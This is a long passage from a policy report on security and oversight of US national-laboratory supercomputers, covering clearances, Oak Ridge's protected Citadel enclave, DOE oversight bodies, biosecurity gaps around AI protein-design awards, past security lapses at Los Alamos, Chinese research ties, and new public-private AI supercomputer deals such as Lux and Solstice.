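Users of Livermore's classified computers need a security clearance, which DOE grants only to people whose jobs require access. The usual clearance for Secret Restricted Data is the Q clearance, and DOE normally gives it only to US citizens. Applicants complete a long questionnaire that covers topics such as past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators then check records and interview people who know the applicant, and DOE officials decide whether the applicant is trustworthy.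 The process often takes months, and checks continue while the person holds the clearance.

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets of a certain level, but they may see only the information their job requires, a rule known as "need to know". Someone studying how the plastics in a warhead age, for example, may have no reason to see the design of its locks. Some weapons data also requires a further approval under the Sigma categories. On a shared computer, administrators apply these limits by controlling which groups can open which files.

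LLNL asks classified users to set their initial password in person at its help desk. Users at other sites receive theirs by post. Both groups then need a computer on the classified network. Not every office has one, so LLNL keeps shared rooms with suitable workstations, as its *Access Prerequisites* describes.

Administrators pose a particular security risk because they need wide access to keep a system running. At Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which specialises in nuclear energy, supercomputer administrators can access users' files for support work. According to INL's *High Performance Computing*, these administrators are all US citizens, although foreign nationals can generally use the machines once the laboratory approves them. Vetting administrators reduces this risk, but the laboratories still have to trust them more than ordinary users.

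Clearance is a much heavier burden than the checks for open machines. It keeps out nearly all foreign researchers, and a new recruit may spend months on unclassified tasks while waiting for it. Even two cleared colleagues in the same laboratory may be unable to discuss their work with each other. These restrictions are easier to accept for warhead designs, which few people need, than for a tool that thousands of scientists might want to use.

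### A protected enclave inside Frontier

Some researchers have unclassified data that is too sensitive for Frontier's ordinary rules. Oak Ridge handles it with a security framework called Citadel, originally designed for the Million Veteran Program. In that program, the Department of Veterans Affairs uses genetic and health data from more than a million veterans to look for links between genes and disease. Citadel now also covers other health records, personal data and information controlled under ITAR.

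*Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* (Fuson, 2023) describes three levels of security at Oak Ridge. The "open" level, used for things such as training, requires only a password. The "moderate" level, which is the normal one for Frontier, requires a token. At this level, projects with some export restrictions cannot share files with other projects or use the long-term tape archive. The "enhanced" level is the Citadel enclave.

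Applicants answer questions about their project's data, and the answers can trigger the enhanced process. Reviewers then consider export-control and legal questions as well as the science, so approval can take longer. Users get a separate username for each protected project. They can connect only from internet addresses that Oak Ridge has approved in advance or through another of the laboratory's secure systems.

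From there they send work to a special queue. Before a job starts, the system reboots the nodes that job will use into a configuration that has no internet access and can reach only a protected file store, Arx2. When the job ends, the system reboots them again to wipe any data left in memory. OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* says rebooting may cause a slight delay. The delay probably matters most to people running many short jobs, since each job has to wait for its own restart.

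Cutting off the internet causes more trouble, because scientists often build their software by downloading pieces from public websites, and those downloads fail inside the enclave. Oak Ridge sometimes gives a team a folder that its members can write to from the ordinary side of Frontier but only read from the protected side. They can then bring software in without giving patient data a way out. A smaller nuisance is that users must keep sensitive details out of file and job names, because unencrypted names could reveal them.

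The protected store has grown from 3 petabytes in 2023 to 32 petabytes, compared with about 700 in Frontier's main store. Any of Frontier's nodes can switch into protected mode, according to OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025), so Oak Ridge does not need to buy a separate computer that might often sit idle. In December 2025 two projects were using protected patient data this way, the veterans' programme and a National Cancer Institute project that trains language models to classify cancer reports. INCITE alone had 50 projects on Frontier for 2026, so the enclave is useful but not yet used on a large scale. Oak Ridge still tells users in its general computing policy that its systems hold no personally identifiable information, which is inconsistent with the enclave's use of protected patient data.

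Outside the enclave, OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) warn, sensitive and open projects normally run side by side, and foreign nationals may be on the system at the same time. File and node permissions keep the projects apart. A project can get a stronger guarantee of separation by reserving part or all of the machine, but this uses up allocation for all of the reserved capacity, even if some sits idle. Reserving all 9,856 nodes for one day would use 236,544 node-hours, about a third of the median INCITE award on Frontier.

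Deleting data is also hard. Oak Ridge requires teams to remove sensitive data within 30 days of a project's end, and provides a program that overwrites the files. Secure deletion is impossible in the tape archive because it spreads data across so many tapes, disks and servers. The facility therefore tells users not to keep sensitive data there for long. It also locks the archive's cabinets and demagnetises any tapes and disks it removes.

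Citadel separates projects mostly through software settings on shared hardware. That suits health records, but Oak Ridge does not allow classified work on Citadel, because a mistake in the settings could expose a weapons secret to everyone else on the machine.

### From open science to secret work

Researchers used Livermore's El Capitan and Los Alamos's Venado for open research before the laboratories moved them to classified networks in 2025. El Capitan's early users included a team preparing a tsunami-warning system for the Pacific Northwest coast. Los Alamos unveiled Venado, a smaller machine designed with AI in mind, in 2024. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories now share Venado, which also runs models from OpenAI.

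New supercomputers break down often in their first months. While a machine is still on an open network, the manufacturer's engineers can log in to fix it without clearances, and outside scientists can run demanding programs that expose faults. The laboratories can also publish the results, which helps other users of similar hardware.

After a supercomputer moves to a classified network, staff have to bring every software update and data file across the gap between networks, and far fewer people can help with a fault. The move is in practice permanent, because the laboratory would have to be certain that no trace of Restricted Data remained in any disk or chip before reopening the machine. Open researchers lose their access for good, although Livermore kept Tuolumne, a smaller version of El Capitan, for unclassified work.

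An early open period is therefore a good way to test a computer but a poor basis for a public service, because scientists need to know whether a machine will still be available once they have adapted their software to it.

### National guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the government's unclassified computers, has tried to standardize these practices. NIST says supercomputers are hard to secure because they are huge, their hardware and software vary widely, many people share them, and they have to be fast. Ordinary security tools can slow them down. Nodes often have to wait for one another, so a security scan that slows one node can hold up thousands.

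NIST's 2024 guide divides a supercomputer into four zones, a design that Guo (2024) also presented to other supercomputer operators in *NIST HPC Security Working Group*. Users log in through the access zone, calculations run in the computing zone, and files are stored in the storage zone. Administrators control the other zones from systems in the management zone. Each zone needs different protection. An attacker with a stolen password can probably reach the access zone, so the management zone should accept connections only from a few trusted people and machines.

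The newer guidance is more specific. Guo, Licata and colleagues (May 2026) adapted 60 of NIST's general security controls to supercomputers. They started from NIST's "moderate" set, meant for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Staff from Argonne, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia were among the co-authors, so the advice reflects experience at both open and weapons laboratories. They present it as a foundation that organisations can adapt.

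The moderate set is reasonable for most research. It would not be enough for classified computers, which follow separate rules, or for any unclassified system whose contents could cause a catastrophe if stolen. The operator of such a system would have to add stronger controls and accept a slower machine.

### France

France also separates weapons computing from open research, although the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) is responsible for both. The CEA's military applications division designs the country's nuclear warheads. France ended nuclear testing in 1996 and, like the United States, turned to simulation. The division has since run its own supercomputers at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, first the Tera machines and later EXA1.

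CEA runs a separate computing centre nearby, the Très Grand Centre de Calcul, for outside users. French academics apply for time there through GENCI, the national body that shares out research computing, and companies can buy into a separate service. In 2023, EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, chose the centre to house Alice Recoque, one of Europe's first exascale machines.

The two centres can share expertise and suppliers without sharing a network. Engineers who learn to run a large machine for the weapons programme can use the same skills at the other centre. However, CEA has to pay for two sets of computers, and French academics can't use spare time on the defence machines. France has much less money for supercomputers than the United States, so its willingness to pay for both sets is good evidence that separate machines are worth having for weapons work.

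## Who checks the labs, and what have the checks missed?

The universities and companies that run the laboratories answer to DOE, which can cut their fees or replace them. DOE answers to auditors and Congress. These overseers mostly look at money, safety and security, and they have caught some serious failures, often late. Nobody seems responsible for asking whether a research project on an open supercomputer could produce something dangerous.

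### The overseers and their powers

| Overseer | Main task | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| DOE site office (field office at the NNSA) | Watches one laboratory day to day | Give the contractor instructions or stop work |
| Office of Science or NNSA headquarters | Grades each of its contractors every year | Cut the fee or put the contract out to bid |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | Inspects safety and security for DOE | Fine contractors for some breaches, including of the rules on classified information |
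| Inspector General | Audits DOE and investigates fraud and misconduct | Subpoena documents, refer crimes to prosecutors and publish recommendations |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits federal agencies for Congress | Publish recommendations and report whether DOE follows them |
| Congress | Sets budgets and holds hearings | Change the law, withhold money or reorganise the department |

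Site office staff see the most, but laboratory employees vastly outnumber them. The site office relies on the contractor to look for and report its own failings, and then checks whether that system works.

The yearly grades let DOE cut a contractor's fee for poor management without replacing the contractor. The Office of Science grades its laboratories on eight goals, three for science and five for management, including one for security. It converts the science grades into one percentage and the management grades into another, then multiplies the available fee by both. For example, a contractor that earned 95 percent for science and 80 percent for management would receive 76 percent of the available fee.

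The NNSA has used its own version of this power at Los Alamos. The laboratory packed a drum of waste wrongly, and in February 2014 the drum burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The accident contaminated workers and closed the repository for almost three years. The NNSA cut the contractor's fee for that year by nearly 90 percent, and in 2018 a new contractor took over.

The University of California had run Los Alamos without competition since 1943, but after scandals over purchasing and security, DOE invited rival bids. The university won the new contract in partnership with Bechtel and other companies, and the partnership took over in 2006. The maximum yearly fee rose from about $8 million to nearly $80 million. The government could therefore withhold much more money, but the contractor probably also had a stronger reason to play down its mistakes.

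The Inspector General and the GAO can demand documents and publish what they find, but they cannot make DOE act. The GAO has kept DOE's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities since 1990. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) describes lapses that were still occurring five years after the 2020 order barred employees of DOE and its laboratories from joining foreign governments' talent recruitment programmes. President Trump dismissed the department's Inspector General and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, but the office still published this critical report in August.

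DOE also has its own inspectors in the Office of Enterprise Assessments. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year End Report* describes their work as independent oversight, enforcement and training, and links to their unclassified assessments. Outsiders cannot read the classified ones, which probably cover the most sensitive computers.

DOE sets many of its requirements through directives, which it writes into the laboratories' contracts. In August 2026 it cut back a group of directives on day-to-day operations. Outside reviewers, including the GAO and the National Academies, had complained for three decades that the system was needlessly complicated, according to the department's announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). The department promised to preserve strong oversight and security, but the announcement did not list the requirements that changed.

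The complaint has some merit. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress criticised NNSA officials for checking many small requirements instead of judging how well the laboratories did their work. Fewer rules could leave inspectors more time for serious risks, but that would help only if DOE kept enough knowledgeable staff to notice problems that no rule describes.

### Who asks what a calculation is for?

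INCITE's questions for its 2027 reviewers do not cover possible misuse, and neither do the criteria that INCITE (2025) published for the 2026 round. The facilities check for prohibited information, but a project that uses only public data can still create a tool with harmful uses.

INCITE does not exclude research with military uses. Parviz Moin of Stanford received 800,000 node-hours on Frontier for 2026 to improve air inlets for aircraft whose wings and body form one shape. INCITE describes the shape as promising for future military aircraft, partly because it is harder to see on radar. The project might not qualify at NERSC, which bars military end uses.

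A 2026 award gave Rama Ranganathan of the University of Chicago, working with Ravi Madduri of Argonne, 550,000 node-hours on Aurora and 90,000 on Polaris to develop BioM3, an AI model for protein design. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility included the award among ten highlights when the facilities announced the year's awards.

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and the order of the amino acids largely determines what a protein does. BioM3 lets a scientist describe a desired protein in ordinary language and receive a suggested sequence. The team builds it in three steps:

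1. It trains the model on protein sequences paired with text from the scientific literature. The model learns to give a protein and its matching description similar numerical representations, and to keep mismatched pairs apart.
2. It refines the representations of the text, so that they carry more useful information about proteins.
3. It trains a second component to turn random noise into a protein sequence by small steps, with the refined text steering each step.

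The team has made some of the designed proteins and reports that they worked as requested in test tubes and in living organisms. It plans to use the INCITE time to turn BioM3 into a general tool for engineering biological molecules, which it expects to be used in medicine, biotechnology, chemical engineering and public health.

The award followed INCITE's rules, and there is no sign that the team intends harm. But someone else could, in principle, use a powerful enough tool of this kind to design a harmful protein. Nobody at INCITE has to consider how likely that is, whether the team should test for it, or whether the finished model should be available for anyone to download.

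At Aurora's measured Linpack speed, 550,000 node-hours is roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, although the team is unlikely to spend all of it on one training run. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order might not have covered a university project, but the Biden administration evidently thought a training run of about this size was worth knowing about.

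Other teams are doing similar work. Azton Wells of Argonne received 400,000 Aurora node-hours to train a model on the genomes of all kinds of living things. Daniel Jacobson of Oak Ridge received 750,000 node-hours on Frontier to adapt a 400-billion-parameter language model to reason about genes and proteins, and plans to share the result with other scientists.

### The rules for biology done on a computer

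Federal policy mostly leaves this kind of research alone. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. That term covers work that makes a virus or other biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously damage society.

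The policy requires scientists to declare in writing whether their proposed research meets its definition. Institutions whose research might meet it must set up a committee of at least five experts. A single national body then reviews the risky proposals that an agency is considering for funding, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists said their research did not meet the definition.

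The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if a team designs new forms of a biological agent on a computer, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent in the real world. A team like Ranganathan's could still have to compare its project with the definitions, but they cover research "with a biological agent", and training a model does not involve one.

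This gap predates the July policy. The 2024 policy it replaced, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, offered only voluntary guidance on computational work. The White House now plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to write their own guidance on applying the new policy, so DOE could still say how it will treat awards of computing time.

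The government's main safeguard applies when a design becomes a physical object. Under a policy issued on 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check the customer and the sequence. These duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the people who build AI design tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

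There is a good argument for this approach. A digital sequence cannot infect or poison anyone, and many AI-generated designs do not work when scientists make them. Checking DNA orders also catches designs from any computer, whereas a rule at DOE would cover only DOE's users. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) quotes experts who already worry that the July restrictions will weaken preparation for outbreaks. Extending those restrictions to software would add to the burden.

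But the Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools do not recognise. The new purchasing rule also binds only people with federal funding, while anyone can use a published model. INCITE already asks experts to read 15 pages about each project, so it could add a question about misuse with little extra work. Its current reviewers may not be the right people to answer it, because an expert in protein folding may not know how someone could use a protein as a weapon.

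### Wen Ho Lee and the Cox Report

Security failures at the weapons laboratories have drawn far more attention than misuse of the open machines, and the most famous case concerned files from a supercomputer. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen, worked on weapons simulation programs at Los Alamos. In the mid-1990s, U.S. officials began to suspect that China had obtained secret information about the W88, an advanced American warhead, and investigators focused on Lee. Los Alamos fired him in March 1999.

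Investigators then searched his computer and found that he had moved weapons programs and data, the equivalent of about 400,000 pages, from the laboratory's classified network to its open one, and had copied much of the material to portable tapes. Nothing in the system had stopped a single employee from doing this. Monitoring his computer might have caught him. Lee had signed a form in 1995 that allowed the laboratory to do so, but FBI agents did not know about it and believed they needed a warrant.

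Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 offences but never with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty in September 2000 to one count of mishandling defence information, and the government dropped the rest. The judge apologised to him for the conditions of his detention. Lee said he had copied the files to protect his work and had thrown the missing tapes away. The FBI searched the local landfill but did not find them. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press.

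The case broke while Congress was already investigating. In May 1999 a bipartisan House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report that concluded China had stolen secrets about America's most advanced warheads and blamed weak security at DOE's weapons laboratories. American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but could not tell how much its weapons owed to spying rather than to open publications and its own research. Scholars at Stanford University later criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and weak inferences.

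Energy Secretary Bill Richardson responded quickly, shutting down classified computing at all three weapons laboratories for about two weeks in April 1999 so that staff could receive security training. He also appointed a retired general to oversee security and expanded lie-detector testing. A presidential panel led by former senator Warren Rudman concluded that DOE could not be trusted to reform itself. Congress created the NNSA that autumn as a partly independent agency inside the department, against Richardson's wishes.

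Creating a new agency did not quickly improve security. The NNSA opened in March 2000, and within weeks Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information were missing from a vault. The 2014 panel concluded that the reorganisation had failed to give the weapons programme the effective management Congress wanted.

### Lost drives and disks

Investigators found the two hard drives in June 2000 behind a photocopier. They had already searched the area, so someone had probably put them back. The FBI found no evidence of espionage. Emergency teams used the drives to prepare for a terrorist nuclear device. Staff had taken them in and out of the vault without signing a log.

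In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos suggested that two classified disks had disappeared. Around the same time, a laser injured a student's eye. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work, and some of it did not restart for about seven months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had issued barcodes for them and entered them in the inventory. The NNSA still cut the university's fee by about two-thirds because the laboratory could not reliably account for its classified material. The GAO reported that the shutdown's cost was uncertain, with the laboratory estimating $121 million and the NNSA $370 million.

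A real loss came to light by accident in October 2006, when police who went to a mobile home in Los Alamos found hundreds of pages of classified documents and some computer drives. Jessica Quintana, who had been scanning old records for a subcontractor, had taken them home, she said, to catch up on work. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. DOE proposed fines of $3 million against the University of California and $300,000 against the new contractor, and in January 2007 the Energy Secretary forced out the head of the NNSA, Linton Brooks. Los Alamos blocked USB ports and began replacing computers that stored classified files locally with ones that kept them on central servers.

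Central storage makes it harder to walk out with a disk. It also removes the need to count thousands of small objects by hand, which the laboratory had done badly. But employees with permission to copy files can still misuse that permission, as Lee did.

Between 2005 and 2009, DOE's Inspector General also found that some sites had not verified foreign visitors' passports and visas, or had let visitors use sensitive computers before a counterintelligence review. Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily that laboratories did not always cancel visitors' badges when they finished their research.

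### Break-ins from outside

In July 2025 hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations, including the NNSA. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reported that Microsoft identified three Chinese groups that had used such flaws since at least 7 July.

The attack reached DOE on 18 July. According to CPO Magazine, a spokesperson said that it affected only a small number of systems, because most of the department used Microsoft's cloud service rather than the vulnerable version, and that the NNSA was moving to safer products. An unnamed source told Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) that the hackers were not known to have taken any sensitive or classified information. This is encouraging, but the source spoke within days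 of the attack, while investigators were still at work. The hackers attacked ordinary office software, so the episode is also weak evidence of how well the weapons computers would resist a determined intruder.

In May 2020, hackers attacked academic supercomputers in Europe more directly, using stolen login details to break into centres in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and other countries. The University of Edinburgh took the British national machine, ARCHER, offline on 11 May, and its managers told users to replace their passwords and login keys. In several cases the intruders had installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

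The attack spread because many scientists had accounts at several centres and logged in to all of them with SSH keys, which are files that prove a user's identity. If a key has no password of its own, anyone who copies the file can use it. An intruder on one machine could collect keys there and use them to enter the next.

Oak Ridge's login tokens would have made this attack harder, because a thief who copied a key file would still have needed the token's changing code. The European centres had more open systems and less at stake, since they mainly held research intended for publication. They still lost days or weeks of computing, and their users had to replace credentials at every centre they used.

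### Chinese partners in open research

Since 2025 Congress has focused on unclassified research. In December 2025 *Containment Breach*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, identified about 4,350 papers published over two years that acknowledged DOE support and had Chinese partners. About half involved institutions that the committee linked to China's defence research and industry, including the complex that designs China's nuclear weapons and universities closely tied to the military.

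These numbers show extensive contact, but not that China obtained secrets. The work was published, and the committee defined China's defence sector broadly enough to include universities that a defence agency only helps to run. Papers also counted if they acknowledged "research support" from DOE, which may mean anything from a large grant to time on a machine. The committee itself complained that many papers cite only a laboratory's overall contract, which hides how much DOE contributed.

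Its case studies are more specific. According to the committee, a professor at Stanford and the SLAC laboratory simultaneously held a post with a subsidiary of China's nuclear weapons complex. The committee also obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, stating that a 12-year partnership with another American professor had helped China develop materials for weapons. That professor had long worked on research paid for by DOE and the Pentagon.

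The committee also said that DOE had allowed people and institutions linked to China's defence sector to use its advanced computing through DOE-funded American researchers. It warned that China "may" exploit this access, which is a concern rather than evidence of harm. Some DOE-funded teams had also used China's national supercomputing centres, which the United States has put on a trade blacklist because of their work for the military.

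Some of the committee's strongest criticism concerned oversight. It said that DOE did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had required a team to take precautions. It also described an unclassified outside assessment of security failings at the laboratories, which DOE's head of counterintelligence later classified. DOE has since dismissed that official, but the assessment remains classified. If this account is right, the department hid criticism of its security from the public and, for a time, from Congress.

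DOE responded in July 2026, when Jeremy Ison, chief of staff to its Under Secretary for Science, appeared before the committee. In *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*, Ison (2026) acknowledged the findings and said DOE was reviewing its whole approach to research security. He said the department had begun extra monitoring during projects and now required some researchers in risky fields to disclose up to ten years of foreign ties. He did not mention the classified assessment in his written testimony.

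Ison and the committee also described DOE's tools differently. The committee said the office that vets grants had no standard way to rate risk. Ison pointed to a matrix of sensitive technologies, including AI, that the laboratories have used since 2019. Both may be right, because the committee found that DOE vets university grants and laboratory staff through separate systems.

The committee traced the problem back to the Cox Report and described the "Los Alamos Club", a nickname for more than 160 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China, where some joined military research. Most had apparently broken no law. In one case that did reach court, Los Alamos physicist Turab Lookman admitted in 2020 that he had lied about his involvement with China's Thousand Talents recruitment programme. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

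### What the crackdowns cost

After the Lee case, Congress temporarily barred citizens of countries that DOE considered sensitive from the weapons laboratories unless they received a waiver. Many Asian-American scientists believed that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. Academic groups urged Asian scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories, which relied on their knowledge, and managers reported difficulty recruiting and keeping them.

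DOE's expanded lie-detector tests also had a statistical problem. Spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people. A 2002 National Academies report illustrated this with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees. DOE later tested far fewer people.

The latest restrictions, from a law passed in late 2024, are broader and limit access to the nuclear weapons sites by citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Ison said that everyone the law covered at the three weapons laboratories lost access except three people with waivers. The case for strictness is strongest at those laboratories because they hold the most sensitive information.

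Some members of Congress want to go much further. Eleven Republican senators asked DOE in January 2026 to ban Chinese nationals from the laboratories, partly to protect AI research (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). In August, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed the GATE Act, which would keep citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba out of all 17 laboratories unless DOE and the FBI cleared them (Washington Free Beacon, 2026).

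A ban would affect many people. In fiscal year 2025, the laboratories employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals, hosted about 1,300 more on long research assignments and received about 1,900 short visits, according to DOE figures in a June letter released by Sen. Mike Lee's office (2026). Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. Supercomputer users seldom need to visit, so barring people from the laboratories would not by itself stop them from using the machines.

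Ison warned the committee that blanket prohibitions could harm American science and said that DOE preferred to tighten controls where the risk was highest. Democrats on the committee argued at the same hearing that the administration's budget cuts and policies were scaring away talented researchers (Select Committee Democrats, 2026). The committee's report countered that the laboratories could recruit from a large pool of scientists with no ties to hostile governments.

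MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the AI workforce, found that in 2022 about as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions came from China as from the United States. A ban on researchers from China that kept only a few specialists out of a physics laboratory could exclude a large part of an AI project's potential staff.

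## What have AI companies changed at the labs?

DOE has long bought its supercomputers from private companies. Since October 2025, companies have also begun to help pay for some of the machines in return for part of the computing time. AI developers now also supply models to the laboratories, including some that run on a classified computer.

### How DOE bought Frontier

Under the older arrangement, laboratory scientists worked out years in advance what they would need to calculate. They wrote those needs into a specification that covered, for example, how fast the machine should run particular scientific programs and how much electricity it could use. Manufacturers competed for the contract. DOE often paid the winner to finish developing chips that were not yet on sale, and it normally ended up owning the computer.

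Frontier took about five years to go from a request for bids to full user access. The laboratories asked for bids on the exascale machines in April 2018, and in May 2019 DOE chose Cray and AMD to build Frontier for more than $600 million. Frontier reached an exaflop in May 2022, and its users got full access in 2023.

The wait let DOE insist on hardware suited to science. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models can train on much less precise numbers, some with only 8 bits. A chip maker that sells mainly to AI companies therefore has little reason to improve 64-bit arithmetic unless a customer like DOE asks for it.

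The Department of Energy introduced the newer arrangement in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). The department and a company both invest in a machine and share its computing power. The department said this would cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that under such deals "we don't go through a long process", according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). He also said the government would no longer design or build the biggest machines. By then DOE had reached agreements with 24 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

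A laboratory can offer a company a site with electricity, cooling and experienced operators, along with a well-known customer. DOE, for its part, does not have to find the whole price of a machine in its own budget. The four main projects have quite different terms:

| Machine | Laboratory and partners | Who pays | Status in early December 2026 | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, with AMD | DOE and AMD, and Oak Ridge leases the machine | Running | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying users, including AMD |
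| Discovery | Oak Ridge, with HPE and AMD | DOE, after a competition | Due in 2028 | Researchers, as Frontier's successor |
| Equinox | Argonne, with Oracle and Nvidia | DOE and companies, in unpublished shares | Late, and apparently not yet open | Researchers, with any company share unpublished |
| Solstice | Argonne, with Oracle and Nvidia | DOE and companies, in unpublished shares | In development, with no public opening date | Researchers, with any company share unpublished |

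### Lux and Discovery

Lux has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs in about 500 nodes. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory leases the machine instead of buying it. Oak Ridge operates Lux and provides the data, space, power and cooling. Laboratories have sometimes leased computers before to spread the cost over several years. The bigger change is that AMD has put in its own money and uses the machine.

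According to its published allocation, Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year to the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme that DOE leads. The other half is for paying users. AMD uses part of that half for development and testing, and offers another part to new public or private partners.

Partners must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, enough to run 40 nodes continuously. The paid half of Lux provides 875,000 node-hours in six months, so it has room for at most five partners of the minimum size, and fewer once AMD takes its share. Projects can last from six months to five years and start in any month. This is far more convenient for a company than INCITE's yearly competition, but it doesn't help a small firm that wants to try out an idea.

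The public descriptions do not give the cost of the lease, the size of AMD's investment or how much time AMD keeps for itself. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who publishes notes on these machines, understands that AMD buys its time on a cost-recovery basis, which would mean that it covers the expense of providing the time without paying a profit. Oracle's role has changed without a public explanation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) described Oracle's cloud service as part of Lux, but Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026.

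The half of Lux set aside for the Genesis Mission provides 1.75 million node-hours a year. If the mission's 297 first-year projects shared it equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours, or less than 15 hours on 400 nodes. Many projects will not need Lux, and each Lux node has eight GPUs, compared with four on Frontier. Still, the public half is small compared with the 37 million node-hours that INCITE awarded on Frontier for 2026.

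Lux also arrived later than DOE promised. In October 2025 the department expected it in early 2026, and by May Tourassi was aiming for July. In the middle of the year Lux was still under construction, and funded projects were due to start in October, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. Lux entered the TOP500 list on 16 November, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported four days later that it was live.

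Even so, DOE went from announcement to working machine in about 13 months, compared with four years from the request for bids to Frontier's first exaflop. The comparison favors the new model, because Lux has about a sixth of Frontier's measured speed and uses chips AMD was already selling, whereas Frontier needed new ones. DOE might have saved much of the same time by holding a quick competition for an ordinary cluster of existing chips.

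Oak Ridge gave up some scientific performance by taking an existing product. Each of Lux's GPUs can do about 5,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers but only 78 trillion with 64-bit ones. Lux is therefore excellent for AI but less suited to traditional simulation.

Discovery, Frontier's successor, follows the older arrangement. DOE held a competition, and HPE will build the machine with a new generation of AMD processors. DOE expects it in 2028 and says it will be far faster than Frontier. AMD says it will have full 64-bit precision for accurate simulations. DOE put the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion but did not break it down by machine or investor.

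The Oak Ridge projects suggest that the two arrangements can work side by side. The laboratory rents a small AI machine now and waits for a larger one that suits both AI and simulation. But this depends on DOE continuing to pay for the slower projects, and an impatient government may prefer to announce the fast ones.

### Solstice and Equinox

Argonne's projects are larger, and the public knows less about them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes two planned machines, Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Equinox with 10,000. Frontier has about 39,400 GPUs of an older type. DOE wants scientists to use the new machines to train "frontier models" for open science, and Solstice could train very large ones. Oracle also agreed to give DOE's researchers immediate access to computers it already had.

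DOE said that construction of Equinox would begin immediately. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* said Equinox would be delivered in the first half of 2026 but gave no date for Solstice. In mid-2026, however, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in the planning stages. Nvidia may have been further along with Equinox than this suggests, because gentic.news reported after a public event in May that the company was setting it up. Equinox evidently missed its target, since the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live was Lux, in November.

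The plan for Solstice may also have changed. According to gentic.news, Solstice will use 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips instead of Blackwell chips. That would give Argonne a faster machine and help explain the delay, but Argonne's and DOE's own descriptions do not confirm the change.

DOE described the deal as "shared investments and shared computing power" but published neither side's share. Lockwood noted that it was unclear who would pay for Solstice, where it would be and what research it was for. Argonne has since said that both Solstice and Equinox will be on its campus, with Equinox in the existing computing centre, but the questions about Solstice's funding and research remain open. Verdict reported that industry would take part in Solstice and contribute its own uses, so companies probably expect a good deal of time on it.

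The missing terms matter more here than at Oak Ridge because of Solstice's size. If Oracle and Nvidia received half of the time, as paying users do on Lux, the public would still have 50,000 GPUs, more than Frontier has. If the companies received 90 percent, the public's share would be no bigger than Equinox, and DOE would in effect be hosting a commercial data centre. Nobody outside the deal can tell which split is closer to the actual one.

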